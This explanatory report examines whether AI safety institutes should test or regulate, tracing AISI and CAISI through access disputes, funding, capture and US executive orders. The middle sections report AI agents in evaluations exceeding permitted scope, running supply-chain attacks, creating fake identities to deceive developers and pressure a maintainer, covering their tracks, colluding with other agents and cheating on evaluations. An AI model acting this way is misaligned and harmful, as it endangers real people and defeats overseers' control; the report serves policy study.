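# Should AI safety institutes regulate or only test? The "not a regulator" distinction and its effect on innovation

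## What it means for a safety institute not to be a regulator

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and several other governments have since set up similar bodies. Most of them cannot order a company to do anything. They test a model if the developer lets them, report what they find, and leave the developer to decide whether to release it. People disagree about whether the institutes, or another body working alongside them, should have the power to enforce rules.

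The British institute, AISI, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart in the Commerce Department was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The argument intensified in 2026 after AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached third-party systems. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a single AI regulator, and in November a Commons committee called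 for a regulator separate from AISI. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AISI believed, though it was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

The British government has not settled on an answer. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the October announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

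### Frontier models, evaluations and two summits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The declaration that governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so the boundary moves as the field advances. This matters little to a laboratory deciding what to test next, but it matters to a legislature because a law has to make clear who must comply. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, called "frontier AI" a poorly defined term and asked for clear legal definitions. Campaigners would draw the line by computing power, and ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* puts it at 10^25 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used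 to train a model.

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers may ask the model for help with a cyberattack or with dangerous chemistry, try to talk it past its refusals (a "jailbreak"), or give it tools and see how long a sequence of actions it can carry out unsupervised. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, also includes tests for societal harms such as manipulation and bias. It acknowledges that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work.

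AISI began as a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and made into a permanent institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), ten countries and the EU agreed at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to build an international network of institutes. Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and have a procedure ready in case a model crossed one. The promises were voluntary, and each company judged for itself whether it had kept them.

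### The wording of 2023

The UK government said that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", which means it neither enforces rules nor decides what they should be. In the same paper, ministers added that AISI would not aim to designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Under their definition, an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test" and sets no conditions for deployment.

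A developer could therefore receive an alarming result from AISI and release the model the next day without breaking any AISI rule. The government did expect companies to act on risks it identified, but it said it was still working out that process with them. Araujo and colleagues instead describe evaluations as tests that should lead to predefined actions depending on the result. Under the 2023 wording, the developer would define any actions that concern a release.

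Ministers' main reason for not making AISI a regulator was that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively, and AISI would supply that understanding. On this reading, "not a regulator" partly means that measurement comes first and legislation later. Ministers did not promise that Britain would never regulate frontier developers, and the paper lists methods for verifying compliance with future regulatory frameworks among the things AISI might build.

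The official description has barely changed since. In a written answer of 28 April 2026, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said AISI's role is to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. He also repeated the British policy that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, so a hospital or bank using a model answers to its usual regulator.

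In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments and with companies. Evaluations were central to that work, at least on paper, but only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then. The American institute had about a dozen staff and detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, did much of what an institute does but was also a regulator.

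Araujo and colleagues thought that the institutes' lack of regulatory powers had helped by keeping them small, quick and out of political fights, and by making companies readier to cooperate. This is plausible, though the institutes were less than a year old and there was no comparable group with powers to judge them against. But Araujo and colleagues also noted that companies may have granted access partly because they feared stronger enforcement if they refused, so the voluntary system may have depended on the threat of a compulsory one.

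They also took the opposing worries seriously. An institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests is open to regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the industry it oversees, and a comfortable voluntary relationship may reduce support for legislation. They also granted that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write technically sounder rules. On balance, they still thought that in most countries an institute would do better not to regulate.

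### Seven powers in one word

People who argue over whether AISI should "become a regulator" may have different changes in mind. In ordinary speech, "regulator" covers at least seven powers, and a law can grant each of them separately.

| Power | What it allows | Who holds it over frontier models in Britain at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To see a model | Testing it, preferably before release | AISI, by voluntary agreement |
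| To demand information | Requiring documents, test results or incident reports | Nobody, for frontier risks as such |
| To publish findings | Telling the public what the tests showed | AISI, where it judges sharing appropriate |
| To set standards | Writing down what counts as a good test or safeguard | AISI can propose them; only a law or contract makes them binding |
| To order changes | Making a developer repair a safeguard | Existing regulators, under their own laws, mostly once a product is in use |
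| To block or withdraw | Stopping a release or pulling a product | Nobody, before release |
| To fine | Penalising a breach | Existing regulators, under their own laws |

Many bodies hold some of these powers without the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes influential guidance on AI risk but doesn't regulate anyone. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Two of them are Ofcom, which oversees communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Both can fine companies, but neither can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, which is the power most people probably have in mind when they ask for an AI regulator.

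The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also treats the powers as separable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, and it lists the missing right of access to models, duty to report incidents and power to halt deployment separately. Parliament could fill any one of these gaps alone, for instance by giving AISI a legal right to test every frontier model before release but no say in the release.

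Examining models, asking for information, publishing findings and setting standards all produce knowledge, while ordering, blocking or fining a company changes what it does whether it agrees or not. The two categories overlap slightly, because a legal demand for information is already compulsion, and a published finding that a model's safeguards are easy to bypass may cost its developer more than a modest fine would.

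The powers also depend on one another. A regulator that could block a model but not test it would have to rely on the developer's own evaluations, which outsiders could not verify, as the UK government observed in 2023. A tester with no legal right to a model can lose access to it. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan has since confirmed that AISI is testing the latest generation, though he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

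Statutory footing can also be confused with regulatory power. A body has statutory footing when it is created by an act of parliament rather than a minister's decision. This protects the body from a change of minister or of mood, but does not in itself give it power over companies. The Tony Blair Institute suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian advises on health data, issues guidance and has statutory independence from the health department, but it has no regulatory powers, which sit with the Information Commissioner. The same paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. The centre was supposed to become independent but never did, and in the contributors' view it became less effective as a result.

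Making AISI a statutory body would not necessarily make it a regulator. An act could cover only its appointments, budget and independence, and place no new obligations on developers. Compulsory powers over companies, however, do need a basis in law. ControlAI's brief cites a government promise to move AISI from an advisory to a statutory body as if ministers had already gone part of the way towards the regulator it wants, but the promise does not necessarily include such powers.

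### Three positions

Most proposals come down to one of three arrangements.

The first keeps the institute as an evaluator only. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should have statutory independence but that regulatory powers would cost it its standing as a trusted technical body and its good working relations with industry. (The paper is less pure than this sounds, since it accepts that a separate regulator for frontier AI may eventually be necessary.)

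The second puts testing and enforcement in one body. ControlAI would turn AISI into a licensing authority with a board that could order a model to be shut down. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also calls for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the committee's proposed regulator could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

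The third option, proposed by the Commons committee, keeps AISI as the evaluator and adds a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers would share less with a tester that could fine them or stop a launch. If they would, there is a case for keeping testing and regulation separate. But if they already share only what suits them, a tester would lose very little by gaining those powers. Expertise also matters, because few people can test a frontier model well, and a separate regulator must either hire its own testers or rely on AISI's findings. Whoever does the testing, somebody still has to decide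 how much risk is too much, which no evaluation can settle.

### Innovation and adoption

Arguments over these arrangements soon turn to "innovation", a term about as ambiguous as "regulator". It can mean developers inventing new AI systems and bringing them to market, or people, firms and public bodies adopting those systems. A rule can affect development and adoption quite differently.

Claims in favour of safety work are mostly about adoption. The UK government wrote in 2023 that by making advanced AI safer, AISI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. Contributors to the Tony Blair Institute paper thought well-designed regulation could also speed adoption, by raising public trust and unlocking investment in digital infrastructure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it.

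The claims against regulation are mostly about its effect on developers. Araujo and colleagues report American critics who see safety measures as a handicap in the race with China, and European groups that fear the AI Act will hurt competitiveness. Supporters and critics of regulation could both be right, because a licensing rule might slow the release of new models and still make a cautious hospital more willing to use the ones that passed.

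The distinction matters more in Britain than in America. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, as The Indian Express notes, so binding rules on frontier models would directly affect mostly foreign companies, while British users would feel most of any change in adoption. Rules on developers would still affect those users, since delaying a model delays everyone waiting to use it, and a developer might keep a product out of a strict market. Start-ups that build on other companies' models are both adopters and innovators.

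The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee starts from OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That is an estimate of what AI might be worth to Britain. It doesn't measure how much of that value depends on trust, or how much of the trust depends on a regulator, which are separate empirical questions.

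## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement

AISI has more money than any other government body that tests AI models, but no legal right to access those models. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the government granted it £240 million in 2025. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is roughly one-eighth as much.

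AISI's staff numbers are harder to establish. It counted more than 30 researchers in its technical team in May 2024, but that figure is well out of date. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, claimed that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The claim is a boast, though the budget makes it believable.

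In July 2026, the government scrapped AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and dealings with AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Because AISI has no basis in statute, ministers could do this without an act of parliament.

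### GPT-6 Astra, from selection to release

AISI tests only some models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it tests those representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate, and AISI tested it shortly before its release that month.

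AISI's access to a closed model like Astra depends on the developer. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement with AISI. AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so AISI can test these models without the developers' agreement. It has tested several, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

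An agreement can give AISI early access to a model and also let it test the model with the cyber classifiers switched off. Classifiers are filters that developers normally add to detect and block dangerous activity. AISI tests with the cyber classifiers off to find out what the model itself can do, so its results apply to a version that ordinary customers never get.

AISI's tests concentrate on a few severe risks. Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, and said AISI's scientists were not there to rule on free speech or bias. AISI gave Astra a simulated security test to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according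 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers, and posted comments from fake accounts disputing correct security reviews. It often asked permission before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

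AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. But after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Developers and ministers can learn of AISI's results before the public does. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the work as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before a system is in wide use. OpenAI published its own safety document for Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September. AISI published its findings on the model on 28 September, so anyone who adopted Astra in the 25 days between did so without them.

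OpenAI made the release decision. Its staff found that Astra could break out of a web browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer, and could also chain together several flaws in a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level on a scale of cyber risk that OpenAI had written itself. The company then decided which safeguards that level required, both against malicious users and against the model acting without authorisation. AISI's results could inform any of these steps, but AISI could not veto them.

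AISI could only tell OpenAI and ministers about its finding, publish it and give advice. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and said sandboxing and monitoring might also be necessary. A regulator with the power to order changes could have made those measures a condition of release.

### The 122 runs of July

Two months earlier, AISI's own testing had produced a similar attack on real people. The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI did a total of 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

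In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs and in one of Sol's 35. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they weren't independent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same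 challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also acknowledged that it had misconfigured the task in some runs, so that it wrongly appeared to the agent to be impossible within the permitted scope. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also left the permitted scope in some runs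 with correct instructions.

In its own published account, OpenAI adds that the task prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had not told the agents what use of the open internet was allowed, and both organisations treat that omission as a possible cause.

AISI was free to make changes within its own operations. It disabled internal access to the most capable models, worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and began arranging an outside review by METR, an independent evaluator. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made. AISI said it was continuing to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could not have required either company to retrain a model or restrict its use elsewhere.

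In this episode, the tester's own choices let the model reach the public, which complicates the usual assumption that public testers are careful and the risk comes from private products. If AISI gains a legal right to test every frontier model, somebody will have to set safety rules for AISI as well.

### Warning the people at risk

AISI can't make developers change anything, so its findings often have their most visible effect on potential victims. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened with professional help and built without a deliberate route for attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost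 $168.

AISI attached a long list of caveats, including that the safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a network error had given the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, called the result a significant step up and told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

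AISI had also tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in April. On 15 April, ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

These warnings are useful and don't need any regulatory power. But they leave the hospital or the retailer to patch its systems, while the developer changes only what it chooses to.

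### What the lack of powers buys

Defenders of the current arrangement argue that developers share more with a body that can't punish them, that specialists are more willing to join it, and that it can change its methods quickly.

Decent evidence suggests that developers share a lot with AISI. They have let it test models before release and without the usual filters. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors, rarely seen by outsiders, that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company's voluntary work with the two institutes led to joint attacks on safeguards against biological misuse and quicker fixes for the weaknesses they found. This is a company's account of its own good behaviour, so it calls for some caution, but it is consistent with what AISI has published.

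Safeguards have also improved while AISI has been testing them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The testers still broke every system they tested. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so AISI can't take credit for all of the improvement.

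None of this shows that AISI's lack of powers is the reason developers share with it. Showing that would require a comparison with a British tester that could issue fines, and there has never been one. Companies also get free work by skilled attackers and a government partner to mention when customers ask about safety, and they would still get both if the law gave AISI powers. But a developer might stop volunteering things it has no duty to hand over, such as an unfinished safeguard or an embarrassing internal result. This seems to me the most plausible version of the argument, and it is much narrower than the claim that cooperation would collapse.

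The claim that not being a regulator helps AISI recruit is weaker. AISI hired senior people from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months, and many researchers would presumably rather run experiments than enforce rules. But the American institute had no regulatory powers either, and in 2024 it was much smaller. Funding explains the difference between the two at least as well. A technical unit inside a regulator could also offer research jobs if the government paid for them.

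AISI's record on speed is mixed. It had the Astra simulation ready within about two months of the July incident, and tested for much the same behaviour: fake identities, pressure on reviewers and malicious code. A body that had to consult on every change to its tests would have struggled to do that. But AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This delay happened even though AISI had no statute to follow. A law requiring developers to submit to testing could also leave the design of the tests to AISI.

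### Goodwill and capture

Critics reply that an institute that depends on developers' goodwill can lose it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

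Dependence on voluntary access may also affect what AISI publishes. If a damaging report could lead a company to withhold its next model, AISI has a reason to soften the report or leave it unpublished. AISI already keeps some distance from policy, and Computer Weekly noted that it took care not to present its 2025 trends report as a set of recommendations. That restraint may be proper for a scientific body, but it also suits companies that don't want a government laboratory recommending laws.

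Judging by what it has published, AISI doesn't look captured by Anthropic or OpenAI. It named Mythos 5 as the source of nearly all the July actions. It quantified Astra's misconduct and showed that the newer model was worse than its predecessors. It also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But outsiders can't see the reports AISI decided against publishing, and its candour so far doesn't prove that it would stay candid if a company threatened to stop cooperating.

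The personal and financial ties are close enough to explain the suspicion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that two years later Sunak sought official advice on taking a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. In October 2026 the government announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports. The laboratory, which will develop medical defences against new pathogens, is separate from AISI, but ministers have still accepted a very large contribution from two companies they are deciding whether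 to regulate.

Scrutiny by Parliament might offset some of this, but it started badly. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July 2026, and the request was not confirmed for almost two months. The committee's chair complained in a letter to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In another letter that summer, about the resignation of a public research agency's head, Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies.

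A regulator would be vulnerable to all of this too. It would need the same scarce experts, and the companies would have more reason to court it. But a legal right of access would remove one source of pressure, the developer's ability to respond to an unwelcome report by withholding the next model.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision was a sign of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

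De Zoete explained the omission in a letter that month to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He stressed that AISI spoke to the company daily and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The US-only restriction does not fully explain the omission, because Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and still let AISI test it, as Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

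The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about the matter at Prime Minister's Questions. The Cabinet Office pointed to the Astra test in response, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models. At that point, one could still treat the Mythos 5.1 case as one company's decision about one model.

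On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House and Anthropic didn't immediately respond.

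When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story. This suggests that partners would get access after the US government rather than being permanently barred, and that Anthropic didn't regard the timing as entirely its own choice.

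On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had access to the latest generation of models and was working with the US government and major developers to assess them. The Indian Express notes that he didn't list all the models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, while the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. So the announcement showed that AISI was still operating, but not that it had received Mythos 5.1. The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence of access, at least for OpenAI, because AISI tested a model newer than the ones in dispute.

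Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to more than that one model. Narayan said he was confident about future testing because of "the conversations we've had" with Washington. If that's right, diplomacy settled the dispute, and neither AISI's technical reputation nor its lack of powers was enough by itself.

### Would a legal power have helped?

If Parliament had already given AISI the right to test every frontier model before its release in Britain, that right would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering the model only to organisations in the United States. Parliament could have written a wider duty covering every model made by any company doing business in Britain, but enforcing it would have meant penalising Anthropic's British business over a product it didn't sell there.

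A legal right would have mattered more for models intended for general sale. The White House reportedly made a request, and a British legal duty would have given a company a firmer reason to decline it than a wish to stay on good terms with AISI. But the company could easily have satisfied both governments by finishing the American review first and making British users wait for a later launch, and AISI would still have seen the model eventually.

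Washington could also have turned its request into an order. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If British law required an American company to hand over a model and an American order forbade it, the company would almost certainly obey the American order, and leave the British market if it had to.

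A further limit, largely unrelated to the United States government, is that a British law triggered by a British launch wouldn't reach a model that an American laboratory was using internally. AISI warned after the July incident that capable agents working inside a developer's own systems may cause harm before any release.

So a legal power probably wouldn't have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1. It might have changed the bargaining over later models, since the company would have had to justify a refusal as a breach of the law rather than the end of voluntary cooperation. That is worth something to a government whose tester depends on foreign firms, but much less than control over whether a model gets tested. Anyone who cites the autumn dispute as proof that Britain needs compulsory testing has to explain how Britain would enforce it.

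### The November letter and the promised standards

On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham with the warning about human control that he quoted to MPs the next day. Burnham had asked AISI to make the letter public, and the government published it that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones, and AISI judged that this had brought the prospect "a lot closer in recent months". It added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for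 global action* quotes both passages.

The second judgement covers the safety methods of the whole industry, including the companies whose cooperation AISI needs. That makes it hard to believe that AISI stays silent for fear of losing access. The judgement also shows that a body without powers can have influence when the head of government listens. Burnham used it to press for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, but a less interested prime minister could have ignored the letter.

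Burnham also gave AISI the new job of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and asked AI companies to work with it on them. At the beginning of December, AISI had not yet published these details. Its closest publication was a 12 October post on technical best practice for frontier developers, which set out the practices it thought most urgent. The Treasury has said the extra £120 million is for developing standards, so the government evidently expects more than one document.

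This moves AISI some way from the role ministers described in 2023. It measures what models can do and will now also propose what developers should do about those capabilities, though it still has no power to compel them. Most leading developers are American, and when Burnham argued for a single set of global principles in September, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

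## The US testing centre: voluntary review before release

President Trump's administration also rejects AI regulation at home, and its testing centre, CAISI, has no more power over companies than AISI has. The White House has nevertheless pushed out one of the centre's directors and halted publication of its model assessments. Separately, the government used export controls to take two models off the market. The American case shows that a testing body may get little protection from not being a regulator, and that the government can still compel companies when testing is voluntary.

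### A tester inside a standards body

President Biden's administration placed the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but doesn't enforce them. According to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the safety institute was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium.

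NIST was an obvious home for that work. Biden's 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems", and NIST specializes in working out how to measure things repeatably. The law probably mattered too. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an executive order can't create new penalties or a licensing regime unless Congress has already granted the power. Biden could give an existing agency a testing team at once, whereas a new regulator would have needed an act of Congress. But because the team had no statute of its own, the next administration could easily rename and redirect it.

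### What the two renamings changed

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the first renaming in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The change repealed no rule, because the institute had never had the power to limit companies, which signed its agreements and followed its guidance by choice.

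Lutnick did not change the centre's core role. It stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and continued testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also gave it work more closely related to international competition, such as comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors in foreign models.

Another of its tasks was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task is in tension with testing, because a foreign regulator might cite a damaging report on an American model. In March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas: adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities was not on the list,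 though secure deployment could include it.

The 2026 renaming changed even less. In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the order's definition, which covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, so the new name suggests much more advanced technology than the centre works on. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six tasks as in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

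### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The administration began to take pre-release testing more seriously in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden years.

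Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made vetting mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary, with a review of up to 90 days. Trump still called off the signing in May, telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reports. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

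The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applies to any "covered frontier model". Security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to be covered. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even though the centre's mandate includes biosecurity.

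Developers decide whether to submit their models. While a model is still under development, a company can ask the government whether it meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, this period comes before the limited release to partners, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that press accounts usually describe.

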